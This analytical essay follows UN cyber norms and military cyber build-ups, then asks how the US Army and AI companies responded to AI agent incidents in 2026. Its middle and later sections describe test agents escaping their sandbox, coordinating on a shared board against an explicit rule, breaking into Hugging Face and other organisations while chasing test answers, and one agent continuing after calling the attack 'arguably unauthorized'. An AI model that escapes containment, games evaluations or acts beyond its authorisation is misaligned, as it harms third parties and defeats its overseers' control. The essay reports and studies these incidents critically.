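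Attribution has also improved since Lynn wrote. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five named Chinese officers with hacking companies, and in 2023 American and allied agencies traced the Turla group's tools to a particular unit of Russia's security service. Persuading other governments is still difficult, partly because much of the evidence is secret. The experts in the United Nations report said that states should substantiate their accusations, and that the launch of an attack from a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government, but they did not create a body to judge the evidence. A state accused at the UN may therefore dismiss the charge as disinformation, as ICT4Peace's *The Weaponisation of Cyberspace and a New “Global Mechanism” at the UN* (2025) warns. The article proposes regular peer review of how states follow the norms, which would at least give them a routine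 occasion to explain themselves.

### Did the promises change behaviour?

Supporters of norms reply that a rule can influence states even without inspections. The UN experts argued that norms set standards governments can use to judge one another's activities and intentions. A publicly agreed standard also makes it easier for a victim's allies to join sanctions, and officials who oppose an operation can point to their own government's promise.

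HCSS describes a "short hiatus" in Chinese commercial theft after 2015, followed by renewed theft as relations with Washington deteriorated under President Donald Trump. In November 2017, American prosecutors charged three more Chinese nationals. HCSS gives several possible reasons for the pause besides the agreement, including the 2014 indictments, the threat of sanctions and the reorganisation of China's forces. Chinese intruders were also becoming more skilled, so theft may have fallen less than it appeared to because more of it went undetected.

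The timing makes it harder to credit the agreement with most of the decline in intrusions. FireEye, an American security company, reported in 2016 that successful intrusions by groups it suspected of operating from China had been declining since the middle of 2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. The decline began soon after the first indictments, which suggests that pressure had begun to work before the agreement. The agreement probably prolonged the decline for a year or two. The same wish for better relations that led China to restrain its intruders may also have produced the agreement, which would explain why the restraint and the agreement lapsed together.

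The norm on critical infrastructure had an even worse start. In December 2015, five months after the UN published the experts' report, attackers cut off electricity to parts of Ukraine. The United States and Britain later attributed the operation to Russian military intelligence, although Russia's expert had accepted the norm. The norm evidently did not restrain a government that had a strong reason to attack, but one violation does not show that it has no effect, because there is no incident to count when a state obeys it.

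After his bleak remark about arms control, Lynn added that any international norms might have to follow the model of public health or law enforcement. Much of the 2015 report follows these models. Sharing warnings about software flaws resembles reporting a disease outbreak, and helping foreign investigators is ordinary police work. These norms can be useful even when nobody knows who is behind an attack.

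### A permanent forum

The expert groups' progress stopped in 2017, when the fifth group failed to agree on a report. The UN then split the work between a working group proposed by Russia and open to all members, and another expert group led by the United States. In 2021 the expert group produced a report that mainly explained the existing norms in more detail.

A second working group finished on 11 July 2025 with a report that every participating state accepted. Meyer (2026) explains in *Global Cyber Security* that the main result was the first permanent UN forum on cybersecurity. France, Russia and China had all proposed designs for such a forum, according to interface's *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity*. The forum, called the Global Mechanism, meets every year and reviews its working methods every five years.

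EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* notes that states still disagree over whether to implement the existing norms or create new binding law, and that the forum's consensus rule gives every state a veto. At the forum's first organisational meeting, in March 2026, Russia disputed the chair's nomination within minutes, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. States also blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, without having to give a reason. The earlier working groups often reached agreement only because their time was running out, so a body without an end date may find compromise harder.

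Russia still wants a treaty. It pressed for binding agreements at the forum's first full session in July 2026, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian association that supports such agreements. Russia later put a draft resolution favouring a treaty before the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and security. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that France and Ukraine strongly opposed it. Ukraine accused Russia of trying to control the forum from outside because it could not do so from within.

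In 2025, governments signed a binding treaty on crime, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, in Hanoi, partly to make it easier for investigators to obtain electronic evidence from other countries. But the convention does not regulate states' own military operations, and its implementation remained unsettled in November 2026, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026).

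Artificial intelligence was outside the last working group's mandate, but it came up repeatedly at the new forum. Delegates said in July that AI was speeding up attacks and helping less skilled attackers, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. One of the forum's two specialist groups, due to meet for the first time in December 2026, will consider how new technology affects critical infrastructure. The norms may need some adjustment for AI agents. Under them, states should not "knowingly" support harmful activity or "intentionally" damage infrastructure, so it is unclear how they would apply to an agent that broke into a foreign hospital's network without anyone ordering it to.

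### Did the incidents lead to limits as well as forces?

The UN talks began nine years before the attacks on Estonia. The attacks could have helped the experts reach their first consensus in 2010, after an earlier group had failed. However, the United States was the only country to vote against Russia's annual resolution from 2005 to 2008, including both autumns after the attacks. It dropped its opposition in 2009, after Obama took office, so the new administration explains the change better than the attacks do.

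The experts' 2015 report reflects Estonia's experience more clearly. Its norms on answering requests for help, controlling the use of one's territory and protecting emergency response teams all match problems Estonia had in 2007. Marina Kaljurand, Estonia's member of the group, had been its ambassador in Moscow when activists besieged the embassy. But other countries also had problems with botnets and unhelpful neighbours, so these norms might well have appeared without her. The Tallinn Manual is more clearly connected to the attacks, because they probably helped the centre that commissioned it find sponsors.

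Agent.btz seems to have contributed very little to these limits. None of them clearly bars states from planting spyware on foreign military networks, and the United States, which also relies on espionage, had no reason to propose such a ban.

States agreed on limits while they built cyber commands, with little conflict between the two, largely because they chose limits that did not restrict their forces. The United States could promote norms at the UN while it built the Cyber Mission Force. The two efforts could support each other, since a norm gives a government grounds to respond when someone breaks it, and a cyber force gives it another way to respond.

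This became harder after the United States adopted its "defend forward" policy in 2018. The UN experts had agreed that sovereignty applies to computer networks on a state's territory, but the new policy involved operating on foreign networks, sometimes without permission. HCSS warned that American operations through allies' networks could damage those allies' trust. A binding treaty against such operations would have conflicted directly with Cyber Command's work, and the United States has consistently preferred voluntary norms.

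Governments also put far more effort into building cyber forces than into agreeing limits on cyber operations. The fourth expert group wrote its eleven norms in four one-week meetings between July 2014 and June 2015, while the American services were still filling more than 6,000 posts in their new cyber teams.

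## Have armed forces answered the AI agent incidents of 2026 by building AI capabilities?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. By the end of October, the US Army had picked one company's bid to build agents for attacking enemy networks and two other companies to build agents for defending its own. The Army had started work on both projects before the public knew about any of the break-ins. The incidents gave officials a new argument for the build-up, but they do not seem to have prompted or slowed it.

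### The break-ins

The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to attack software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do, so it used weaker safeguards than on its public products. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet.

Agents had been getting around such restrictions during training since May. On 12 May one of them left a note for other agents on a shared internal server, and two weeks later another reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the managers who handled an outage of that server in early July did not realise what had caused it. They fixed some weaknesses, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were online again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning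 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's technical report that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible. On 19 July an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's own network led its staff to the source of the intrusion. Attribution took only five days from Hugging Face's announcement because OpenAI came forward, disclosing its part on 21 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face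 had by then reported the intrusion to the police. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

The agents were cheating on a test. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. Most of the agents already had the right answer to their task, but some had read online that the test also checked how a solver had found the answer, so they kept looking for more. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have raised any agent's score. In its recorded reasoning, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then gave a reason to continue.

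METR, which evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board and found that about 700 had joined the attack. It published its analysis with Redwood Research, another research organisation, on the same day that OpenAI published its own. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the two organisations to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore leaves out the missed warnings of May and June and the week after 13 July, when agents gained control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. For those periods outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account, which is fairly self-critical, but OpenAI chose what to release.

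Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations, some as early as April, Anadolu Agency reported. Agents that had not been told to attack anything also broke into Australian government computers, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*.

The Hugging Face case is limited evidence of what AI models on sale can do, since the main model was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. That prediction matters more to a defence ministry than the accident, because it implies an adversary could soon do the same thing on purpose.

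### Which came first?

The table puts the incidents and the military programmes in one sequence. All the dates are in 2026.

| Date | Incidents and disclosures | Military programmes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | | Pentagon launches its AI strategy |
| April | Earliest of the Anthropic breaches | Army Cyber Command sets up Task Force Lexington |
| 27 April | | Army holds the exercise that leads to Project Griffin |
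| Early May | | Cyber Command and the NSA announce an AI task force to their staff |
| 24 June | | Army presents ECHOTRIBBLE to companies |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | Army publishes a notice for ECHOTRIBBLE |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three breaches | |
| 19 August | | Army reveals Task Force Lexington |
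| Late August | OpenAI publishes its full report (26 August) | Companies submit proposals for Project Griffin |
| 8 October | | Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE |
| October | | Army picks two companies for Project Griffin |

Five of these programmes had begun in some form before 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the intrusion. OpenAI's leaders did not connect their own agents to the intrusion until 20 July, and Anthropic did not disclose the April breaches until the end of the month. The incidents therefore cannot have started any of the five programmes, unless officials heard about the Anthropic breaches privately, but they could have affected how the programmes developed later.

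Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's part of the cyber forces built up since 2010, had been planning for agents for years. In spring 2023 its commander, Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, told her staff to start using AI and automation. The resulting plan foresaw semi-autonomous agents by 2033, according to the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future*. In August 2025 she described about a dozen AI projects at a conference, some of which involved agents, according to FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025). One suggested to the Army's test attackers how to break into a network but left the decision to them. In the long term, Barrett wanted AI to carry out defensive operations by itself.

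There were also early signs of interest in using AI for attack. In an issue of The BYTE, an Army brigade's magazine, from before mid-April 2026, a commander wrote in the introduction that the government was already using AI in "even offensive cyber". This is weak evidence of what was in service, but it shows that officers could discuss the idea openly months before the break-ins.

The Pentagon's strategy of 12 January was broader. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "AI-first" force and named seven leading projects, including a network of agents to help plan and run military campaigns. The strategy focused on speed and competition with other countries.

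### What happened in the spring?

The two task forces date from April and early May, and they fit the release of Claude Mythos better than they fit the break-ins. Anthropic released the model in April but restricted who could use it because it was so good at finding security flaws. Politico reported on 20 May that Cyber Command and the NSA had formed a joint task force, and several articles relay the story, including ForkLog's *Pentagon Forms Task Force to Deploy Advanced Hacking AI Models* (2026). The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* identifies the immediate trigger as the arrival of models that can find flaws faster than the best human hackers.

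General Rudd, who leads both Cyber Command and the NSA, announced the task force in an internal email. A Cyber Command officer runs it, and most of the technical expertise comes from the NSA. Its job is to work out how to use commercial models safely on the most secret American networks. Charles Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, said the task force was necessary for both attack and defence.

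Emil Michael, the Pentagon's senior official for research and engineering, gave a defensive reason in May. Defense One (2026) quotes him saying that the government had to examine what Mythos could do to government systems, rural hospitals and wastewater plants, so that it could fix them "before adversaries get the same ability". Michael was worried about hostile states and criminals, and his argument did not cover the possibility that an American company's agents would break into somebody's network by accident.

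Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, Barrett's successor at Army Cyber Command, gave a more practical reason for Task Force Lexington. In DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, he said the command needed more workers and that creating agents was the fastest and easiest way to get them. His explanation is believable because military cyber units have struggled for more than a decade to recruit and keep skilled people. His staff had visited technology specialists on the West Coast and learned that a small group with no other duties worked best. The task force has about ten people under a lieutenant colonel.

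By August the command had 17 groups of agents searching the Pentagon's network every day. The task force was already four months old when Eubank revealed its existence on 19 August. His announcement followed a string of disclosures by AI companies, as DefenseScoop pointed out, so readers could easily have mistaken the task force for a response to them.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

The Army's most aggressive project is ECHOTRIBBLE, a planned tool that would move through an adversary's networks by itself and "neutralize" targets there. Army Cyber Command's technology centre is developing it with a defence non-profit in Augusta, Georgia. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) revealed on 19 October that a document the Army gave to possible contractors described the project as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. Neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or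 completely, or deleting it.

Biddle wrote that the Army wanted to harness the very technology that had been breaking into computer systems unexpectedly. That describes the technology fairly, but the Army's project began before the Hugging Face break-in and so was not a response to it. In *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, Stanciuc (2026) found from public records that the Army had presented the project to people from 29 organisations on 24 June, 17 days before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

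The formal notice appeared on 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The timing must be a coincidence, since the Army had already shown companies its slides three weeks earlier. Still, every company that answered the notice could have known about the incident, and they submitted 65 papers. Five firms presented their ideas in early October, and the Army picked one on 8 October, twelve weeks after the notice. There is no sign in the schedule that the incidents gave anyone second thoughts.

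The June slides listed a prototype for about 23 November and allowed roughly six months for the work. The Army had not yet written the contract when it made its choice in October, so the prototype has probably slipped into 2027 unless the Army has shortened the work. For now, ECHOTRIBBLE is evidence of what the Army wants, but not that the tool can be made to work.

### Project Griffin

Project Griffin is the most likely to be a response, because the Army asked companies for proposals only after the disclosures. It is meant to produce agents that monitor the Army's network sensors and react to intruders without waiting for a person to type commands. The agents could, for example, temporarily block some traffic or repair a known weakness.

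Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal adviser on cyber matters, traces the project to an exercise earlier in the year. The Army had invited leading technology companies to the Pentagon and asked how it should respond if an adversary launched thousands of autonomous attacks at once. AFCEA, a defence technology association, reports that officials identified about 20 possible capabilities and narrowed them to three projects, including Griffin. Pugh's description matches a 27 April event publicised in the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The scenario was a crisis in the Indo-Pacific, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), and OpenAI was one of the companies that took part.

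Officials cited the incidents when they presented the project in August. Wayne Sok, who manages products for the Army's defensive cyber programme, told a conference in Augusta that the attack on Hugging Face was a "reality check" and pointed out that nobody had intended it. "Now think of the intended effects", he said, adding that the Army was trying to get ahead of those. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* quotes him at some length.

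This is the clearest case of an official using an AI agent incident to argue for a military capability. Sok's reasoning is sound but incomplete. If agents can break into a technology company by accident, a hostile government could presumably use them to do more damage deliberately, and human analysts would be too slow to keep up. But the Army had already built its April exercise around almost the same threat, so the incident made an attack it had already imagined more believable.

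The events of July may also have affected what the Army asked for. The solicitation requires a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions within seconds, a way to undo what the agents have done, and a complete record of every step. Administrators must be able to set the confidence threshold the system has to meet before it acts. Sok worried that badly secured agents "roaming around" the network would give attackers something new to exploit. The July events are a good reason for all of these requirements, but a careful buyer might have included them anyway.

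Companies had until 27 August to reply, and they sent 108 proposals. The Army cut the field to ten and then chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, as ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* reports. Pugh had said that the awards would come on 16 October. The two awards are worth $2.6 million together, less than a thousandth of the budget that Cyber Command controls. The number of proposals is better evidence of the industry's interest than of the Army's commitment. If the Pentagon is spending heavily on agents for cyber operations, it is doing so in programmes it has not announced.

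### How much supervision do the agents have?

Eubank told the conference in August that humans were still responsible for every risk and that the command had not "turned any agents loose". In October he again said that a person checked all the agents' work, MeriTalk reported. Each agent fills a human worker's role, such as data engineer or network analyst, and is trained to the same standard. Human teams check the agents daily and retrain them after mistakes.

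Eubank does not expect the current guardrails on agents to last. "How do we incrementally reduce the guardrails over time?" he asked at the October conference, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. He also wondered whether people were ready to let an agent act. Ceder, who covers the services for Military Times, describes a board inside the command that decides which tasks an agent may do without supervision. Saving time is one reason to loosen control. Eubank claimed that an agent had done in two days what used to take a support officer six months, and much of that gain disappears if a person has to check every step.

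Eubank said none of his agents had strayed so far, and he credited a "tight framework". That is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI would probably have given a similar answer in June. One of its teams had seen the warning signs by then, yet the company still took about seven weeks to grasp what its agents were doing. The Army's agents may also be less risky because they are probably weaker than the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Eubank's command has deliberately avoided the largest commercial models, partly because of their cost and partly because he thinks the use of AI lacks proper governance.

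ECHOTRIBBLE, by contrast, must "operate with minimal human oversight", including inside air-gapped networks, according to the project's web page. An agent in such a network can't easily ask its operators for permission, so they would have to decide in advance what it may attack. Help Net Security reports that they could give it triggers that define the target and the place. Eubank's assurances are about agents that his command already uses, so they don't strictly contradict this plan, but they also provide little information about it.

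The difference matters because the Army can correct mistakes more easily on its own networks. If a Griffin agent blocks the wrong traffic there, an administrator can read the log and reverse the command. If an offensive agent disables the wrong machine abroad, its operators may not find out, and they have no authority over the network to repair it. Senior officials rejected operations on foreign computers during the agent.btz clean-up partly for this reason, and the Army now wants software that could make some of the decisions about such operations itself.

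### Did anyone in uniform want to wait?

Pugh has come closest to answering this directly. In August he accepted that autonomous agents raise unresolved legal and policy questions. In October he said, "We can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears." He argued that criminals and hostile states would use AI whatever rules the United States adopted, so U.S. defenders needed the same tools.

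His argument is strongest for defence, because attackers choose how fast to attack an Army network, and delaying Project Griffin would not slow them down. The argument is weaker for ECHOTRIBBLE, because being able to attack another country's network with agents does not stop that country's agents from attacking an American one. Supporters might reply that the threat of retaliation deters attacks, but Cyber Command's experience gives little evidence that it deters minor intrusions.

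Eubank called the use of agents a "delicate dance" because agents act much faster than the people supervising them. He wanted to give them more freedom gradually, and also to "stay ahead of everybody else". He, Pugh and Sok all treated the danger of rogue agents as an engineering and management problem to solve along the way, and none of them argued for pausing a programme.

Some in the Army's academic institutions are more cautious. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), a research agenda hosted by the military academy at West Point, expects real gains in detecting and recovering from attacks, but argues that agents are developing faster than the means of deploying them responsibly. Nothing suggests that the agenda affected the schedule of either project.

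The sharpest criticism came from outside, after the ECHOTRIBBLE documents leaked. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats was "incredibly dangerous". He said that AI systems had knowingly attacked the wrong targets. Krueger founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, but OpenAI's records support his claim about the targets. They show that at least one agent had noted that Hugging Face was outside its task before the attack continued.

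Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* quotes two other critics, who were more specific. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, asked what path an agent would take to its target. If an adversary were working through an American water utility's computers, he said, an agent chasing it could take down the utility too. William Marcellino, who studies military uses of AI at the RAND Corporation, said young Marines can be trusted with live ammunition because they know enough about the world to recognise when to hold back. He thought publicly available AI lacked this knowledge.

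The Hugging Face records suggest that Marcellino's diagnosis is slightly off. The agents seem to have had the knowledge, since some of them recognised that the attack was probably out of bounds, but it did not reliably stop them. This is arguably worse for a military buyer, because better training in the rules of engagement would not necessarily fix it. Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions about how it would prevent unintended damage.

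The Pentagon kept adopting agents through the autumn. An officer on its generative AI task force said on 6 November that an agent built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut the time for one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

### Companies and civilian government

OpenAI reacted to the break-in much more directly than the Army did. It locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some large training runs, isolated its test environments more tightly and spent more on monitoring its agents' reasoning. In its report it called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that it might sometimes have to slow the development of new abilities until its safeguards caught up. The Hugging Face incident was only part of the reason for these changes, since OpenAI also cited the abilities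 of GPT-6 Astra, a more powerful model it was preparing to release.

OpenAI paused one kind of training for only two weeks and restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. In late September it announced a second, wider pause after another agent got past its internet controls during training, the Press Trust of India reported. Anthropic also stopped some outside security tests and its riskier training exercises for several weeks. Both companies had caused incidents and had strong reasons to slow down, including the risk of lawsuits and the fact that the incidents had also affected their own networks.

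The federal government relied on voluntary measures. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. It has no legal force. A few days earlier, following a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Such a channel could help if an American agent escaped into a Chinese network, because China could ask the United States about it before assuming that Cyber Command had sent it. The United States would find that question harder to answer once the Army has agents designed to enter such networks.

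The accord covers how companies manage themselves, and a channel for incidents does not restrict what either country may build. Trump has opposed stronger guardrails and told the UN General Assembly in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Pugh expressed the same view in October. Most of the slowdown in the United States came from the companies whose agents caused the incidents, while the Army kept to plans it had made before them. All of the military programmes described here are American, and most belong to one service, so they are weak evidence of how armed forces elsewhere will respond.

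## How well do the cyber cases predict responses to AI agent incidents?

The US Army started its AI agent projects before the public knew that agents had broken into anything, so those projects are little evidence of how governments respond to such incidents. The longer record of the cyber commands suggests that incidents will speed up plans agencies already have, that agencies that start by defending their own networks will gain wider powers, and that binding limits will come late or not at all. However, cyber operations followed this pattern under particular conditions, only some of which hold for AI agents.

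### The forecast and its conditions

An incident can speed up a plan only if something is delaying it. South Korea was already planning a cyber command, and Robert Gates apparently favoured a single American one before he ordered its creation. In both cases an attack gave officials a reason to stop waiting. Little was delaying the Army's AI projects. The Army took only twelve weeks to go from a public notice to picking a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE, its planned tool for attacking enemy networks. It still lacks an agent that reliably stays within its orders, and another break-in would make that problem more obvious without solving it.

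An incident would probably help a stalled plan more, such as the proposal for a separate Cyber Force, which a Senate committee narrowly rejected in June 2026. If AI agents seriously damaged military networks, the proposal's supporters would have a new argument for a reorganisation they already wanted, as Keith Alexander did in 2008.

US Cyber Command waited eight years for broad permission to operate abroad, but the Army designed ECHOTRIBBLE mainly for offence from the start, without waiting for its defensive agents to fail. The agents' freedom to act without approval could still widen, and the head of Army Cyber Command already wants to increase it. The military might also gain access to more networks. Homeland Security leads the protection of civilian systems, but an agent spreading through private companies' servers would strain that arrangement much more than agent.btz did.

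Binding limits on cyber operations came late because governments wanted to keep spying and could not verify limits on weapons. Both obstacles remain for military AI agents, but neither applies to rules for companies. A government can require a company on its own territory to report incidents, and can inspect its records and fine it, without needing a rival government to do the same. The forecast that limits will come late is therefore fairly convincing for armed forces but much weaker for AI developers.

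### When the developer is known

Nobody could order whoever wrote agent.btz to help clean up, and Russia refused to help Estonia's prosecutors. The US government has far more influence over Anthropic. During tests between May and August 2026, its agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said officials immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent a repeat. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI products that hack websites.

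Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up on 4 October to coordinate AI policy. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force began work by telling AI companies to report incidents. The force's charter raises the question of whether the law should require companies to report security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force's recommendations are due in February 2027.

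If Congress turned them into law that year, a binding rule would come less than 18 months after the Hugging Face break-in. Governments at the UN took 17 years from Russia's first resolution to agree on eleven voluntary norms. But a duty to report is a modest limit, and a task force cannot impose it alone. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that Congress had not authorised the task force.

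Unlike a foreign intelligence service, a known developer can also pause, as OpenAI did. But the company decides when a voluntary pause ends, and OpenAI's first one lasted two weeks.

Officials may still shift their attention from accidents to adversaries. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that after the force's first meeting, Clayton named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors and said, "We need to stay ahead of them." On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Although this is law enforcement rather than a military build-up, it targets people who would misuse AI, whereas the summer's incidents came from companies testing their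 own models.

Private companies hold the strongest AI models, which makes it harder for the military to dominate the response. In 2008 the NSA's staff found both the worm and a remedy, which helped the agency's director win control of Cyber Command. No agency has a comparable lead in AI. In November 2025, Generous, Cook and Pruet wrote in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that the government had little ability to use the most powerful models for many important defence needs, because it lacked the computing infrastructure and bought technology too slowly. The government's dependence on the companies also gives officials a reason to treat them leniently. Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, is a vice chair of the force that will recommend rules for some of the Pentagon's potential suppliers.

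All of this assumes an American developer. If the next serious incident involves a Chinese company's agents, or a model that anyone can download and run, US officials will have nobody to summon. They will face the same uncertainties as in 2008, including whether a foreign government was responsible, and the cyber cases will be a much better guide.

### The Morris worm

The Internet worm of November 1988 resembles the 2026 incidents more closely in one respect, because its author was an American who caused more harm than he intended. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wanted to show how weak security on the Internet was. The Second Circuit appeals court's ruling in *United States v. Morris* (1991) describes how his program went wrong. Before copying itself to a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already there. Morris worried that programmers would fake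 a "yes" to keep it out, so he made it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often it would check the same machines, and copies piled up until many computers slowed to a halt or crashed. He and a friend sent anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late.

Press accounts said the worm infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of those on the Internet. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors, traces that figure to an estimate for one university. A Harvard researcher thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate and estimated the cost at $100,000 to $10 million. The worm destroyed no files. University experts removed it from most sites within two days, with little help from the government.

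Six days after the worm appeared, two computer scientists proposed a 24-hour response team in a memo to the head of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to Communications of the ACM. DARPA established the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University on 14 November. CERT had a central staff of five and more than 100 specialists on call, but it had no authority over anyone's computers.

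CERT is evidence against the claim that incidents only speed up existing plans. GAO found that nobody had plans or procedures for such an emergency, so the worm seems to have prompted the creation of a new institution within twelve days. It probably helped that the team was tiny and took no power from anyone. Gates's merger, by contrast, took a headquarters away from another agency's director.

The prosecution also went better than the auditors expected. They had warned that no federal law specifically covered computer viruses and that the closest one, from 1986, was untested. A jury convicted Morris under that law, and he received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The appeals court upheld the verdict, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter computers without permission, but not that he meant to do damage.

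CERT was only partly civilian. DARPA paid for it, and the institute that housed it existed to bring new software into defence systems. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) proposed a national centre designed jointly by the NSA's computer security centre and the civilian standards agency. DARPA (1988) presented CERT as a prototype for other teams that those two agencies would help to create. The military was involved throughout, but it created a help desk for network users. A defence department can evidently respond to a domestic accident without building a fighting force.

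The parallel with 2026 is weakest on the law. Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers, but there is no sign that OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's. The Second Circuit noted that Congress had not wanted to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. A court that followed the reasoning used against Morris might therefore clear an AI company, and a prosecutor would need a different law or evidence that the company knew what its agents were doing.

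The institutions have also changed, since the Pentagon had no cyber command seeking new missions in 1988. CERT did not make military forces unnecessary. The first task force for network defence followed ten years later, so a civilian response to AI agent incidents would not rule out a later military one.

### Accidents and attackers

If most harmful incidents are accidents, better engineering will prevent more of them than armed forces can. The best evidence comes from *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, November 2026), a study of public reports since January 2025. It covers 199 verified incidents in which an agent's own action did the harm. Of these, 72 did harm in ordinary use, and 62 of the 72 involved no attacker. The agent was usually doing the task its user had set and missed an everyday hazard, such as a test database that was also running a live website.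 By contrast, 88 of the 89 demonstrations by researchers involved an attacker.

To test what had caused the harm, Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents offline in 108 versions. Nearly all the versions had a matching control that lacked only the hazard blamed in the original report. Five current models repeated the harm in 18 to 33 percent of runs, compared with at most 1 percent in the controls. The researchers say they reproduced the harm in 89 percent of the versions, but that figure includes older models and versions they adjusted after a failure. Before those changes, the five current models reproduced the harm in just over half of the versions.

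The researchers also rebuilt the start of the Hugging Face incident. Seventy agents worked separately, and 35 could not finish because their decryption keys had gone to other agents. One line in a settings file mentioned a shared message board. Eleven of the 35 stuck agents asked for their keys there, the first after about a minute. When the line listed a read-only page instead, none of the 70 posted. In another run, with slightly different instructions, 39 of 50 stuck agents used the board despite a rule against messaging other workers. The researchers used a small model and did not try to reproduce the break-in itself. Even so, these results should worry a commander who plans to control agents with written orders.

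Wang and colleagues used AI models to label the incidents. When another model relabelled the 72 incidents, its labels matched the originals in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker. Even if all six disagreements involved attackers, 56 of the 72 would still be accidents. More importantly, the study excluded incidents in which the agent's owner was malicious, so it would leave out a hostile government that sent its own agents into American networks. The finding is therefore good evidence that when agents in ordinary use do harm, it is mostly by accident, but it does not measure how often states attack with agents, which is the Army's concern.

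It is still relevant to the Army's own agents, which will have wide access to important networks. In the rebuilt incidents, asking the user to confirm an action was one of two defences that eliminated the harm. Project Griffin, however, is meant to react to intruders without waiting for a person.

### Should armed forces prepare for AI outside human control?

OpenAI could stop its agents once it understood what was happening. But if agents copied themselves onto computers in several countries and found ways to pay for more, a pause by their developer would achieve little. Threats might not work either. Generous, Cook and Pruet, affiliated with the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, argue that deterrence depends on an opponent who weighs consequences and changes course to avoid punishment, and that an uncontrolled AI system might do neither.

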